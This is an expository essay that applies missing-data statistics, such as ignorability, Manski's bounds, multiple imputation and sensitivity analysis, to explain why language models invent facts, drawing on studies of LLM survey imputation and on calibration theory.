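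How much a wrong assumption about why data are missing matters depends on what one wants to know. In *3.8 Nonignorable missing data*, van Buuren constructs a population with an average systolic blood pressure of 150 mmHg, in which people with low readings are more likely to have none on record. About 12% of the readings are missing. The recorded ones average 151.6 mmHg and the missing ones 138.6. An analyst who ignores the mechanism overestimates the population average by only 1.6 mmHg, because most readings are recorded, but overestimates the missing readings by an average of 13 mmHg. Statisticians usually want the population average, but a person who asks a chatbot about an unrecorded fact wants the missing value itself and so faces the larger error.

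### What silence says about a claim

The same formula applies to things a language model has never read. Take a claim that is true with probability 0.10 before anyone looks for evidence. Let d be the probability that someone would have recorded it if it were true, and assume for now that nobody records false claims and that the model knows everything on record. If the model knows of no such record, then

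P(true | silence) = 0.10 (1 − d) / [0.10 (1 − d) + 0.90]

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.1, and d is the probability that the model would have read about it if it were true. For the claim that a major earthquake struck a certain city in a certain year, d might be 0.95. If the model has read nothing about it, the probability falls to 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.006. For a private detail, such as that a particular shopkeeper disliked olives, d might be 0.02, and the probability falls only to 0.098 / 0.998, or about 0.098. A model that has read nothing about either claim should deny that the earthquake happened but leave open whether the shopkeeper disliked olives.

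In terms of odds the rule is simpler, because silence multiplies the odds by 1 − d. The earthquake goes from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 180. (If people sometimes record false earthquakes too, silence is a little less informative.)

It is too generous to assume that the model can recall everything on record. A report may be missing from the training text, or the model may have been trained on it but be unable to retrieve it. If the model can produce only 60% of the earthquakes on record, its effective d is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and silence lowers the probability only to about 0.046, eight times the earlier figure. A model with little knowledge of a subject should therefore draw weaker conclusions from failing to recall something.

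People seem to take the absence of a memory as evidence that something didn't happen, which Gentner and Collins (1981) call a lack-of-knowledge inference. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, they asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't, because it was "not something that one would forget".

They tested it on 14 undergraduates with short scenarios, such as one about a niece who remembers seeing an oriole and a starling. The students rated how likely it was that the niece had also seen a robin, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In some versions, they learned that she did not remember seeing one. Across all the scenarios, that information lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. The drop was much larger for memorable things like the robin (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for less memorable ones like a wren (from 0.12 to −0.59).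 The average was −1.46 when the person who did not remember was an expert on the subject and −0.10 when the person was a novice.

Both effects match the calculation, because d is high for a memorable event, which people would store, and for an expert, who would know. The sample was small and the students were judging other people's memories, so the study is better evidence that the inference makes sense to people than of how well they apply it to their own memories.

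To use the inference on their own memories, people need some idea of how much they know about a subject. Gentner and Collins guessed that people judge this by how many similar facts come to mind, but a second experiment, also with 14 students, went against the guess. Forgetting an item should have lowered the rating more when the person in the scenario could recall five similar things rather than two. Instead, it lowered the rating by 0.63 points with five and by 1.32 points with two. Gentner and Collins suggest that the longer lists may have drawn attention to how likely the event was, and away from what the person knew. The experiment therefore doesn't explain how people judge their own expertise. A language model needs to make a similar judgement, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers suggests that recognising a name is a poor substitute for it.

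Ignorance can also be useful when the question is a comparison. *Inference from Ignorance* examines the "recognition heuristic", in which someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. The guess is often right because people talk more about large cities. Someone who has heard of both can't use the heuristic, so knowing less can sometimes lead to better answers. The heuristic depends on the gaps being non-ignorable. If people were as likely to have heard of small cities as of large ones, recognizing a city would be no help in judging its size.

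### Closed and open worlds

Database designers had to decide what a program should answer when it finds no record. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two policies. Under the open-world assumption, a program asserts only what it can prove from the database, so a missing record doesn't establish whether a fact is true or false. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats any basic fact that it can't prove as false. The closed-world assumption suits an airline timetable, where the absence of a listed direct flight between two cities means that there isn't one.

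In the silence calculation, the closed-world assumption corresponds to d = 1. Everything true would be on record, so silence lowers the probability to zero. At d = 0, silence doesn't change the probability, and the gap is ignorable. Most questions people ask a chatbot fall between these two cases.

Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, tried to program the middle ground in SCHOLAR, a system that taught geography by conversation. They point out that a catalogue of lunar rocks can support the answer "no" if it lists no basalt, but a geography database that lists no American volcanoes can't show that there are none. The same person can have a complete list for one question and an incomplete one for another. Most American adults know the states well enough to say that Moldavia isn't one of them, but can't rule out a small American town of that name.

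When SCHOLAR had no direct evidence, it could estimate something like d. Asked whether Guyana produces rubber, it compared how much information it had about Guyana's crops with how important rubber was in countries it had recorded as producers, such as Peru. The more information it had about Guyana and the more prominent rubber was elsewhere, the more confidently it answered "no". People who reason this way can be wrong. One man told the researchers that Venezuela was the only South American country making money from oil. He apparently assumed that he would have heard about any others, but other countries were making smaller amounts.

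Collins and colleagues proposed marking the closed sets in memory, because closed sets are rarer than open ones. Researchers on knowledge bases, which store facts in a form that programs can query, later developed this idea much further. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and Ghosh, 2023) surveys ways to treat part of a knowledge base as complete while leaving the rest open, and to estimate how much is missing. It also covers methods for finding negative statements worth storing. "Stephen Hawking did not win a Nobel Prize" is a good candidate, since many people would expect the opposite.

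The response indicator R shows only that a cell is empty, so a program also needs a completeness mark to tell whether the value is unknown or doesn't exist. A language model has no list of topics marked complete, although it may have learned something similar from text. Its training data contain many complete lists of American states but no complete list of shopkeepers who disliked olives.

### What writers leave out

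Training text is a selective record of the world. Writers seldom mention what their readers already know, and they have little reason to point out most things that aren't true. Collins and colleagues make the same point about memory, noting for example that people don't store the fact that Mexico has no king. Training text therefore contains plenty about kings and almost nothing about their absence, so a model has to infer the absence.

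Writers also rarely write about what they don't know. Someone who doesn't know a village doctor's birthday is unlikely to publish a page saying so. Text is therefore like a table from which someone has deleted the empty cells along with R. It contains many more questions followed by answers than questions followed by "nobody knows", so a model trained on it may learn to answer a question about a birthday with a date.

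Obscure people and places leave fewer traces, so the lack of a record is weaker evidence that an event involving them never happened. A large earthquake in a modern city produces news reports and scientific measurements. In a remote region two centuries ago, the chance that a record survives might be 0.3 instead of 0.95. With the same prior of 0.10, the probability that an earthquake happened if there is no record is then about 0.07. A model that assumed 0.95 everywhere would put it at 0.006, about 13 times too low. It would wrongly deny events mostly in the places with the fewest records. The PhantomBench results give some reason to worry about this, because the models reacted to rare real terms in much the same way as to invented ones.

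Selection also affects which outcomes a model treats as typical. Suppose 1% of the people in some group were murdered, and someone records 90% of the murders but only 10% of the ordinary deaths. Murders then make up about 8% of the recorded deaths. Among the people whose cause of death is unrecorded, only about one in 900 was murdered. A model that fills these gaps by imitating the recorded cases will invent far too many murders, even if it has learned the recorded deaths perfectly.

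Some gaps in the text are probably close to ignorable, such as an obscure person's birthday. Fame strongly affects whether anyone publishes the date, but the model can often tell from the question whether the person is famous. Being born in March instead of October hardly changes the chance of publication, though being born on 29 February might, because people like to mention it. A model can therefore reasonably use the birthdays of recorded people as its distribution for an unrecorded one, though any single draw will almost certainly be wrong. It can't do the same for whether the same person won a Nobel Prize or survived a plane crash, because people would have written about either.

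Rubin's condition about distinct parameters can also fail for text. A country too poor to keep good records probably also differs from richer countries in infant mortality. The number of missing records is then a clue to the mortality rate, even if a baby's survival had nothing to do with whether officials there registered the birth.

### Manski's objection

All of these judgements depend on assumptions about d, which nobody can check from the text alone. Manski makes a similar complaint about official statistics. In 2001 the US Current Population Survey interviewed 89,063 families, and 43.6% had missing income data. Without any assumptions about the missing incomes, the share of families in poverty could have been anywhere from 11.0% to 31.5%. (The range is narrower than 43.6 points, presumably because many of these families reported enough to show whether they were poor.) The Census Bureau's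 imputations gave 14.6%.

That estimate in effect counts about 18% of the undecided families as poor. That share may be right, but it comes from the assumption that families who don't report their income resemble similar families who do. In 2011 the range was 13.9% to 33.9%, and the imputed rate was 17.6%. The imputed rate had risen by three points in ten years, but the two ranges overlap so much that without assumptions the data don't show whether poverty rose or fell.

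Multiple imputation doesn't solve this problem. As a sample grows, every completed dataset gives the same estimate of an average, which is right only if the imputed values have the same mean as the missing ones. Manski regards the "multiple" part as a computing technique for approximating an average that the assumed distribution already determines. In the example of the reluctant boys, an analyst who fills in missing weights by drawing from the weighed boys will count about 19% of the missing boys as heavy, when the true figure is 68%, however many datasets they complete.

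Manski also argues that an analyst who trusts a distribution should insert its mean, which gives a more precise estimate than random draws. This is true when estimating an average, the quantity Manski studies, but inserting the mean doesn't help with quantities that depend on the spread, as the experiments with ozone readings showed.

Imputation sometimes adds no information. Some medical researchers have data that link patients' outcomes to one set of genetic markers, and separate data that link those markers to a second set. They fill in the second set from the first and then study how it relates to the outcomes. Because the filled-in markers depend only on the first set, they carry no further information about the patients. Similarly, a detail that a chatbot invents from the wording of a question may make the answer look richer, but a reader learns nothing from it that wasn't already in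 the question or the model's general knowledge.

Rubin accepted that correct results need a correct model of the missing data, and he made whoever prepares the dataset responsible for providing it. Manski replied that assigning this responsibility is futile if nobody can fulfill it.

### Answering without knowing the reason

Manski's remedy is to report the range that the data allow. For a yes-or-no question about a population, let m be the share of cases with no answer and p the share of "yes" among the rest. Then the true share of "yes" lies between

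p(1 − m) and p(1 − m) + m

A chatbot asked about American poverty in 2001 could say that the rate was between 11.0% and 31.5%, and that it was 14.6% if families with missing incomes resembled similar families with complete income data. This would be a better answer than 14.6% alone. If the user needs one number, Manski suggests the midpoint, since it minimizes the largest possible bias. The midpoint here is about 21%, which counts half of the families whose poverty status is unknown as poor. Few people familiar with American incomes would choose it as their best guess.

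The range works well for a survey because most of the answers were recorded. When the question is about one unrecorded fact, m is 1 and the range covers every possible answer, which for a birthday is the whole year. The method becomes useful again only with additional evidence. For example, the record of Shakespeare's baptism rules out any birthday after it.

Before turning to untestable assumptions, van Buuren recommends looking for data that explain the gaps. Children who refuse to be weighed may agree to a waist measurement, and waist size predicts weight. *6.2 Ignorable or nonignorable?* cites simulations in which leaving out such a variable did little harm if no more than a quarter of the data were missing and its correlation with the incomplete variable was 0.4. With half of the data missing or a correlation of 0.9, the harm depended on how the gaps arose. For the earthquake, a model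 with access to search could look for a catalogue of earthquakes covering that region and century. If the catalogue exists and doesn't list the earthquake, the model has a much better reason to say "no" than its own failure to remember one.

The next step is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions. For the blood-pressure data, van Buuren fills the gaps as if they were ignorable and then subtracts 5, 10 or 15 mmHg from each imputed value. He considers 5 and 10 mmHg the most likely adjustments and 20 mmHg too extreme. Medical regulators like simple adjustments like these. A researcher can increase the adjustment until the drug no longer appears to work, and readers can judge whether an adjustment of that size is believable.

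The silence calculation has a similar threshold. Suppose a model should flatly deny a claim only if its probability is below 1%. If the probability starts at 0.10, silence lowers it that far only when d is above about 0.91. So the model may say that no such earthquake happened if it would have at least a 91% chance of knowing about one that did. Otherwise it could say, "I know of no such earthquake, but records from that region are poor." This tells the user what the conclusion depends on, so a user who knows the region's archives can correct it.

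If d is uncertain, the model can report a range of probabilities. With d anywhere from 0.02 to 0.95, the probability of the claim lies between 0.006 and 0.098. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning Under Incompleteness* develops a general rule for updating beliefs when the process behind the gaps is partly unknown. But a wide enough range of assumptions makes any answer vague. Van Buuren advises against sensitivity analysis for its own sake, and prefers a carefully built imputation model to a set of scenarios that nobody has good reason to believe.

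A range is also awkward for someone who has to make a decision. *Addressing Missing Data Mechanism Uncertainty Using Multiple-Model Multiple Imputation* (Siddique, Harel and Crespi, 2012) describes a way to get one result from several assumptions. It uses data from a trial of depression treatments for 267 low-income women near Washington, in which between 24% and 38% of the monthly interviews were missing. The missing interviews could bias the results in either direction, depending on the reason. A woman might not answer the phone because she was too depressed, or because she had recovered and was out.

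Their method first draws an assumption and then draws several imputations under it, and repeats both steps. The assumption takes the form of a multiplier. A value of 1.2, for example, means that the missing scores are 20% higher than comparable observed ones. With M assumptions and N imputations under each, the total variance is

T = U + (1 + 1/M)B + (1 − 1/N)W

W measures how much the estimates vary under the same assumption, and B now measures how much they vary between assumptions. In the earlier example of the larger growth study, five imputations gave an average weight of 48 kg and a standard error of 8.3 kg. Suppose two other assumptions about the unweighed children give averages of 53 and 58 kg, with the same spread within each. Then U = 9, B = 25 and W = 50, so T is about 82. The pooled average is 53 kg, and its standard error is 9.1 kg. In simulations, Siddique and colleagues found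 that including this extra uncertainty can improve coverage.

Ordinary repeated sampling from a chatbot leaves B out, unless the model happens to change its assumptions between answers. A developer could vary them deliberately by telling the model in some runs that records of the subject are nearly complete and in others that most have been lost. Nobody has shown that a model would adjust its answers by the right amount. The results would still depend on which assumptions the developer chose, so Manski's objection would then apply to that choice.

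Pooling also hides information when the answer is a single probability. If d is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.5 or 0.95, the pooled probability of the earthquake is about 0.05. That may be the right number for a bet, but a user who sees only "5%" can't tell that it would be nearly 10% if records were poor and less than 1% if they were good.

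## Language models that fill in survey answers

Some survey researchers use language models to fill in answers that respondents skipped. This is literally imputation, whereas a model's invented birthday is only analogous to an imputed value. The program has the response indicator R, which marks the missing answers. Researchers can also delete real answers on purpose, have the model replace them, and measure the coverage of 95% confidence intervals, as statisticians do to test other imputation methods.

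### The likeliest answer can be the wrong one to fill in

A simpler test is to count how often the model predicts the deleted answer correctly, but the worse method can score higher on this test. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals support a proposal, and a model has these percentages but no other information about the people whose answers are missing. It could give each person the most likely answer for their group, or draw answers at random in that group's proportions.

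| Filled-in answers | Correct | Conservatives in favour | Liberals in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Random draw | 52% | 60% | 40% |

A random draw is correct with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Always filling in the most likely answer is correct more often, but it turns a 20-point difference between the groups into a 100-point one and removes all disagreement within each group.

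Numerical predictions distort data in the same way, as the ozone readings showed. In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, Van Buuren (2026) simulated a variable that two others predict weakly and deleted half of its values at random. Adding random noise to the predictions corrected the distortion but doubled the average squared error, from 0.40 to 0.80. The error doubles because the true and imputed values each scatter around the prediction with variance σ², so the squared difference between them averages 2σ². A researcher who chooses the method with the smallest error will therefore choose the one that distorts the data.

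*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* compares language models with other imputation methods on 29 tables, 20 from well-known public datasets and nine artificial. It measures quality only by how far the filled-in values are from the true ones. On the public datasets, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash did best. With 20% of the values missing completely at random, their typical error was about 19% of a variable's range, compared with 24% for the best of the other methods. On the artificial tables, the statistical program MICE had smaller errors than either model, except when values were missing not at random, in which case the methods performed about equally well.

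The models had probably seen the public datasets in training, since the researchers chose the datasets by asking Gemini to name 20. A model that remembers a table can recall the missing values, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would fill gaps in new data. The paper also measures hallucination oddly, by counting how often a model failed to return a usable table, which happened 15% of the time with GPT-4.1 Nano on the artificial tables and never with Claude or Gemini. An invented value in the right format doesn't count, although readers are least likely to notice that kind of error.

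### Synthetic respondents

Political scientists had already found too little variation in language models' survey answers. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) replaced whole respondents instead of single answers. They described 7,530 real participants in the American National Election Study to GPT-3.5 Turbo by details such as age, race, income and party. They then asked the model to rate its feelings toward various social and political groups from 0 to 100, as each person would.

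The synthetic ratings were fairly close to the human ones on average, but they varied less, and their partisan differences were too large. These errors could have misled someone deciding how many people to include in a new survey. Americans' preference for their own party over the other one had grown since 2012 by 7.8 points in the human answers (standard deviation 31.4) and by 12.5 points in the synthetic ones (standard deviation 16.1). For a 99% chance of detecting the change, a survey would need about 300 respondents based on the human data, but only 33 based on the synthetic data.

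When Bisbee and colleagues used regression to relate the ratings to people's characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the synthetic and human data, and about a third of those had opposite signs. The model is long out of date, and its answers to the same prompt changed within three months, after OpenAI updated it.

An overall average can be right even when the estimate for every group is wrong. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where 30% of one and 70% of the other would answer "yes". A model that predicts 50% for both gets the overall share right but misses the 40-point difference between them.

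Models can also exaggerate differences. Hou and Wang reanalyzed two collections of experiments that other researchers had simulated with GPT-4. The simulated effect was larger than the human one in 68% of comparisons from psychology and management experiments, and in 53% from text-based US survey experiments, though the 53% could easily be chance. Their review covers 27 studies that compare language models with human answers or behaviour, but only two tested the coverage of confidence intervals.

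### A test by coverage

*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) did test coverage. It used six open-weight models to impute more than five million answers in data from a US opinion panel run by the Pew Research Center, two German election surveys (2021 and 2025), and a US health survey.

The main comparison used 140 opinion questions from the Pew panel. For each question, the team took 500 people who had answered it and deleted half of the answers in five ways. One way left answers missing completely at random. Two left more gaps at one end or the other of the recorded scale of political ideology (missing at random), and two left more gaps among high or low answers to the question itself (missing not at random).

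Each method then filled every gap five times. In each completed dataset, the team fitted a line relating political ideology to the opinion, then used Rubin's rules to pool the five slopes into one estimate with an interval. An interval counted as correct if it contained the slope for everyone in the survey who had complete answers, including people outside the sample of 500.

With zero-shot prompting, the model received the question and a description of the person, but no other people's answers. In the better setup, the prompt also contained the answers of the 10 or 100 most similar respondents. The team picked this setup from 84 candidates using a separate set of questions. The model gave a probability for each possible answer, and the program drew from those probabilities. The main statistical method for comparison was predictive mean matching (MICE PMM), which copies the answers of similar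 "donors". The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals.

| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, zero-shot | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MICE PMM | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
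| Deleting incomplete rows | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

MICE PMM reached the target except when answers were missing not at random, where its assumption about the gaps is false. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b estimated the slopes about as accurately as MICE PMM, but its intervals were 16–27% narrower and missed the true slope more often. The other four models did no better. Without examples, coverage for one of them fell below 0.4 when answers were missing at random.

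Deleting the incomplete rows gave slightly better coverage than the best language model in all three columns. This test favors deletion, because a linear regression stays unbiased when missingness depends only on the predictor, as it did in the last column. Deletion gave less accurate slopes than gpt-oss-120b when answers were missing not at random. Still, a language model that takes about 15 minutes to fill in one question on specialized hardware should have a clearer advantage over deletion. The statistical methods took one to seven seconds, mostly on a laptop.

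The language models' results also depended on the topic. Across the 14 Pew surveys, coverage for MICE PMM never fell below 0.86. With 100 examples, coverage for the language models fell as low as 0.76 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.50 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and was lowest in the surveys on race in America and on gender and leadership. Prior exposure to the data doesn't obviously explain the differences. Coverage for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.78 on both German surveys, although one took place before its training data ended and the other after. On the health survey, which also took place after, it did about as well as the statistical methods. Larger models might do better, but the team used only models that researchers can run themselves, so that sensitive answers stay private.

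### Why accuracy ranked the methods badly

Holtdirk and colleagues also compared how 84 setups for Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked on the usual accuracy scores with how they ranked on coverage or error in the slope. The correlation between the rankings was at most 0.32, and it was near zero or negative when answers were missing not at random. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, accuracy did predict the quality of the results, so the problem depends on the model.

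As in the example of conservatives and liberals, part of the reason is that accuracy rewards giving everyone the most likely answer, while the best setup sampled from a range of possible answers. With TabPFN, a network for tabular data, coverage on the questions the team used for tuning was 0.42 when it always gave the most likely answer and 0.90 when it sampled from its unchanged probabilities. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the answers too random and lowered coverage to 0.66.

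Comparing the overall shares of each answer works better than accuracy, but only if the missing answers are ignorable. Ranking ten methods by this measure gave much the same order as ranking them by slope error when answers were missing at random (a correlation of 0.90), but not when they were missing not at random (0.08). In the second case, the recorded answers are a skewed sample, so any method that learns from them reproduces the skew. Zero-shot prompting doesn't use the recorded answers, so it came closest to the true shares, but its coverage was among the lowest because it got the relationship between opinion and ideology wrong.

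A language model's outside knowledge may still be useful when the recorded answers are misleading. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest using it in sensitivity analysis to propose ways the missing answers might differ from the recorded ones. Nobody can check such a proposal from the data, but nobody can check the assumption that the answers are missing at random that way either.

### Intervals of the right width in the wrong place

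To see why the language models' intervals missed, the team repeated the whole procedure 100 times for each of two questions, using Qwen3-30B-A3B. One question was about how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. With 100 examples in the prompt and answers missing completely at random, only 19% of the intervals contained the true slope, compared with 93% for MICE PMM.

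The intervals usually missed the true slope because the estimates were 0.14 too low on average and the intervals extended only about 0.10 to either side. Their width was right for the scatter of the estimates. The estimated slope had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the repetitions, so an interval should be about 2 × 1.96 × 0.05 ≈ 0.20 wide, and the average width was 0.198.

Choosing among the answer options at random lowered the slope by 0.085, because random answers have no relationship with ideology and pull the slope toward zero. The model's answers lowered it further, which suggests that they linked ideology and opinion in the wrong direction. Overconfidence alone wouldn't lower the slope, because an overconfident model that has the direction right makes the relationship look too strong, as in the example of conservatives and liberals.

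On the other question, about how often people see doctored videos, 96% of the intervals contained the true slope under the same conditions. The team chose these two questions as examples of bad and good performance, so they don't show how common each result is. In an appendix, the team also attributes the failure on the first question partly to the narrow intervals. Both explanations can be true. An interval can match the variation between samples and still omit uncertainty about the model itself, because all five draws rely on the same assumptions about ambition and ideology.

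Too little spread can therefore explain only some confabulation. In this experiment, the program had the location of every gap, the model gave probabilities instead of a single confident answer, and the analysis used several draws. The results on some topics were still badly wrong because the model was wrong about people's opinions, and a higher temperature wouldn't correct a relationship whose direction is wrong.

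Generating more answers can even make matters worse. Hou and Wang consider a question to which 45% of people would answer "yes", while the model gives that answer 50% of the time. If M is the number of generated answers, σ² their variance and b the bias, the average squared error of the estimated share is

σ²/M + b²

At M = 100, both terms are 0.0025. At M = 1,000, the first falls to 0.00025 and the second stays the same. The nominal 95% interval narrows around the wrong value, so its coverage drops from 81.4% to 10.9%.

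The false precision also distorts estimates that combine generated and real answers. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, a real survey estimates a share with a variance of 0.0025, and a larger generated survey estimates it with a variance of 0.0001 but a bias of ten percentage points. An analyst who weights the two by their stated precision gives the generated survey 96% of the weight, but its best weight is about 20% when the bias is included.

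### Correcting the model with real answers

Researchers can measure a model's bias if they have true answers for some people. Prediction-powered inference, which Hou and Wang review, uses such answers to correct an estimate. Suppose that n people have answered a question and that researchers know only the characteristics of M others from the same population. The model predicts an answer f(X) from each person's characteristics X, including the people whose real answer Y is known. The estimated average is then

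θ̂ = (λ/M) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − λ f(X_i))

where the first sum runs over the M people without answers and the second over the n people with them. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At λ = 0 the formula ignores the model and gives the average of the real answers. At λ = 1 it takes the average prediction and adds the average error that the model made on people whose answers are known. If the model predicts 50% support in both groups but only 45% of those who answered said "yes", the correction is −5 points and the estimate is 45%.

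The correction removes the bias on average, however bad the predictions are, provided that both groups are random samples from the same population and the researchers didn't train the model on the answers they use for the correction. Good predictions also make the estimate more precise. Hou and Wang give an example with 100 real answers, 900 people without answers and a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and answers. The best λ is 0.9, and the variance falls from 0.00250 to 0.00169, about what 148 real answers would give without predictions.

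In practice, the gains can be smaller. In one study that Hou and Wang cite, the correction improved precision on a question about diet as much as about 14% more interviews would have, provided the researchers tuned λ. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than estimates made without the model. This happens when the predictions vary a lot but correlate weakly with the real answers. Asking the model about the same people again doesn't help much, because M is the number of people, not the number of generated answers.

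A more serious problem is that people who skip a question may differ from those who answer it. Suppose the model predicts 50% support for everyone, but true support is 45% among those who answered and 55% among those who didn't. The correction lowers the estimate for the second group from 50% to 45%, which doubles its error. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the method is still biased when answers are missing not at random. To fix this, researchers would have to get answers from a random sample of the people who skipped the question.

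The method also corrects only the average and leaves each filled-in answer unchanged. A company that used a chatbot to fill in 10,000 missing customer ages could check 200 of them at random and get a sound estimate of its customers' average age, but it still wouldn't know which of the other 9,800 were wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for one person's birthday needs that answer to be right, and knowing the average error on other people's birthdays can't correct it.

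## Calibration and the facts a model has never seen

Suppose a language model has learned how common each birthday is, but has learned nothing about 10,000 obscure people except their names. If it draws a date for each person from that distribution, about the right number of birthdays will fall in each month, but only about 27 of the dates will be correct (10,000 / 365). Researchers could still call this model "calibrated", because the word has several meanings.

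Generative calibration means that a model's statements occur with the right frequencies, as the birthdays do here. Confidence calibration means that the confidence a model states matches its accuracy. In an example the statistician A. P. Dawid gave in 1982, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Behavioural calibration, a term from OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, means that a model answers if its chance of being right is above a given threshold and otherwise abstains.

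A model can have any one of these without the other two. In the table, three imaginary chatbots answer questions about people whose birthdays they have never seen. All dates are equally common, the chatbots' training text always gives a date, and the threshold for answering is 50%.

| What the chatbot does | Dates have the right frequencies | Confidence matches accuracy | Respects the threshold |
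|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a random date and claims to be 95% sure | Yes | No | No |
| Always answers "1 January" and puts its chance of being right at 1 in 365 | No | Yes | No |
| Says "I don't know", but if pressed gives its best guess a 20% chance | No | No | Yes |

Evidence about one kind of calibration is weak evidence about the others. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprint a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D matched how often those options were right, and afterwards they matched less well. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from the generative calibration in their theorem, which is hard to measure in a real model.

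Behavioural calibration is easier to test. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalties made guessing worthwhile only above 75% or 90% confidence, all four scored below zero, meaning that fewer than 75% or 90% of their attempted answers were right. They would have scored higher by never answering.

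### Estimating how much is missing

We can roughly estimate the total probability of the facts missing from a training corpus from how often the facts in it repeat, even though we can't list the missing facts just by reading the corpus. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else in the corpus. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain its fact. The next statement from the same source is in nearly the same position relative to the full corpus, so the missing mass, which is the probability that this statement gives a fact the corpus lacks, is also about 20%.

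The algebra is short. Let p_i be the probability that the next statement gives fact i. After n statements,

E(missing mass) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

E(share appearing once) = (1/n) Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p_i in each term, and on average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n. A single estimate also varies by chance. Under a general guarantee that Kalai and Vempala use, there is a 95% probability that it falls within about 16 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 statements, and within about half a point for a million.

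The estimate is a share of all statements rather than of different facts. If the other 800 statements repeat 80 well-known birthdays ten times each, the corpus contains 280 different birthdays, and 71% of them appear only once. The missing mass is still about 20%, because people mention the well-known birthdays so often. The estimate also describes what writers would mention next, which may differ from what users ask. If users mostly ask about obscure people, far more than 20% of their questions will be about facts missing from the corpus.

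A larger corpus doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In many collections, a few items are very common and most are rare, and the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which can make a repeated fact look rare.

### Why a calibrated generator invents facts

Kalai and Vempala connect the missing mass to confabulation. Their theorem is about "arbitrary" facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because it follows from a rule.

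The theorem assumes an idealized world. The training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes. Each contains at most one arbitrary statement, which is always true. Many more possible statements are false than true. Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. There are also no prompts to set the topic.

Let MF be the share of the n training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Then, with at least 99% probability,

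hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small if the corpus is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Mis is the model's miscalibration in the generative sense. In its simplest version, one sorts all possible statements into groups according to the probability that the model gives them. For each group B, one compares the total probability in the model, g(B), with the total in the source, p(B):

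Mis = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|

If 20% of the training statements appear once and Mis is 0.05, then at least about 15% of the model's statements will be false.

About 20% of the source's next statements would be new to the model. This share is the missing mass, and a calibrated model has to produce new statements at about the same rate. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so nearly all of its new statements will be false too.

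This argument depends on calibration. A model that outputs only "yay" never states a falsehood, but it is badly miscalibrated, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Kalai and Vempala consider a model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time and ordinary text the rest of the time. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its outputs, and its log-loss, the usual measure of prediction error in training, rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document. That increase is small for a long document, so a model can predict text well on average and still rarely hallucinate.

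The lower bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorizes the training facts and outputs a random unseen statement with probability MF. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most MF.

The theorem doesn't explain some of the best-known confabulations, such as invented references. The titles of books and articles usually appear on many web pages, so few should appear only once in a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent titles, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the real ones.

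### A good imputation can be a bad answer

In imputation terms, the unseen facts are the missing values, and the missing mass is their share of the data, weighted by how often they come up. A calibrated generator fills these gaps with draws from a realistic distribution. When the facts are arbitrary, these draws can give good aggregate estimates even though the individual answers are nearly always false. The 10,000 invented birthdays, for example, would give a good estimate of how many of those people were born in March, but each date would be wrong with probability 364/365. Better calibration wouldn't make the dates more accurate, since the distribution is already right.

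The theorem has no equivalent of the response indicator R. Every output in its setup is factual, false or empty, so a model can't label a date as a guess.

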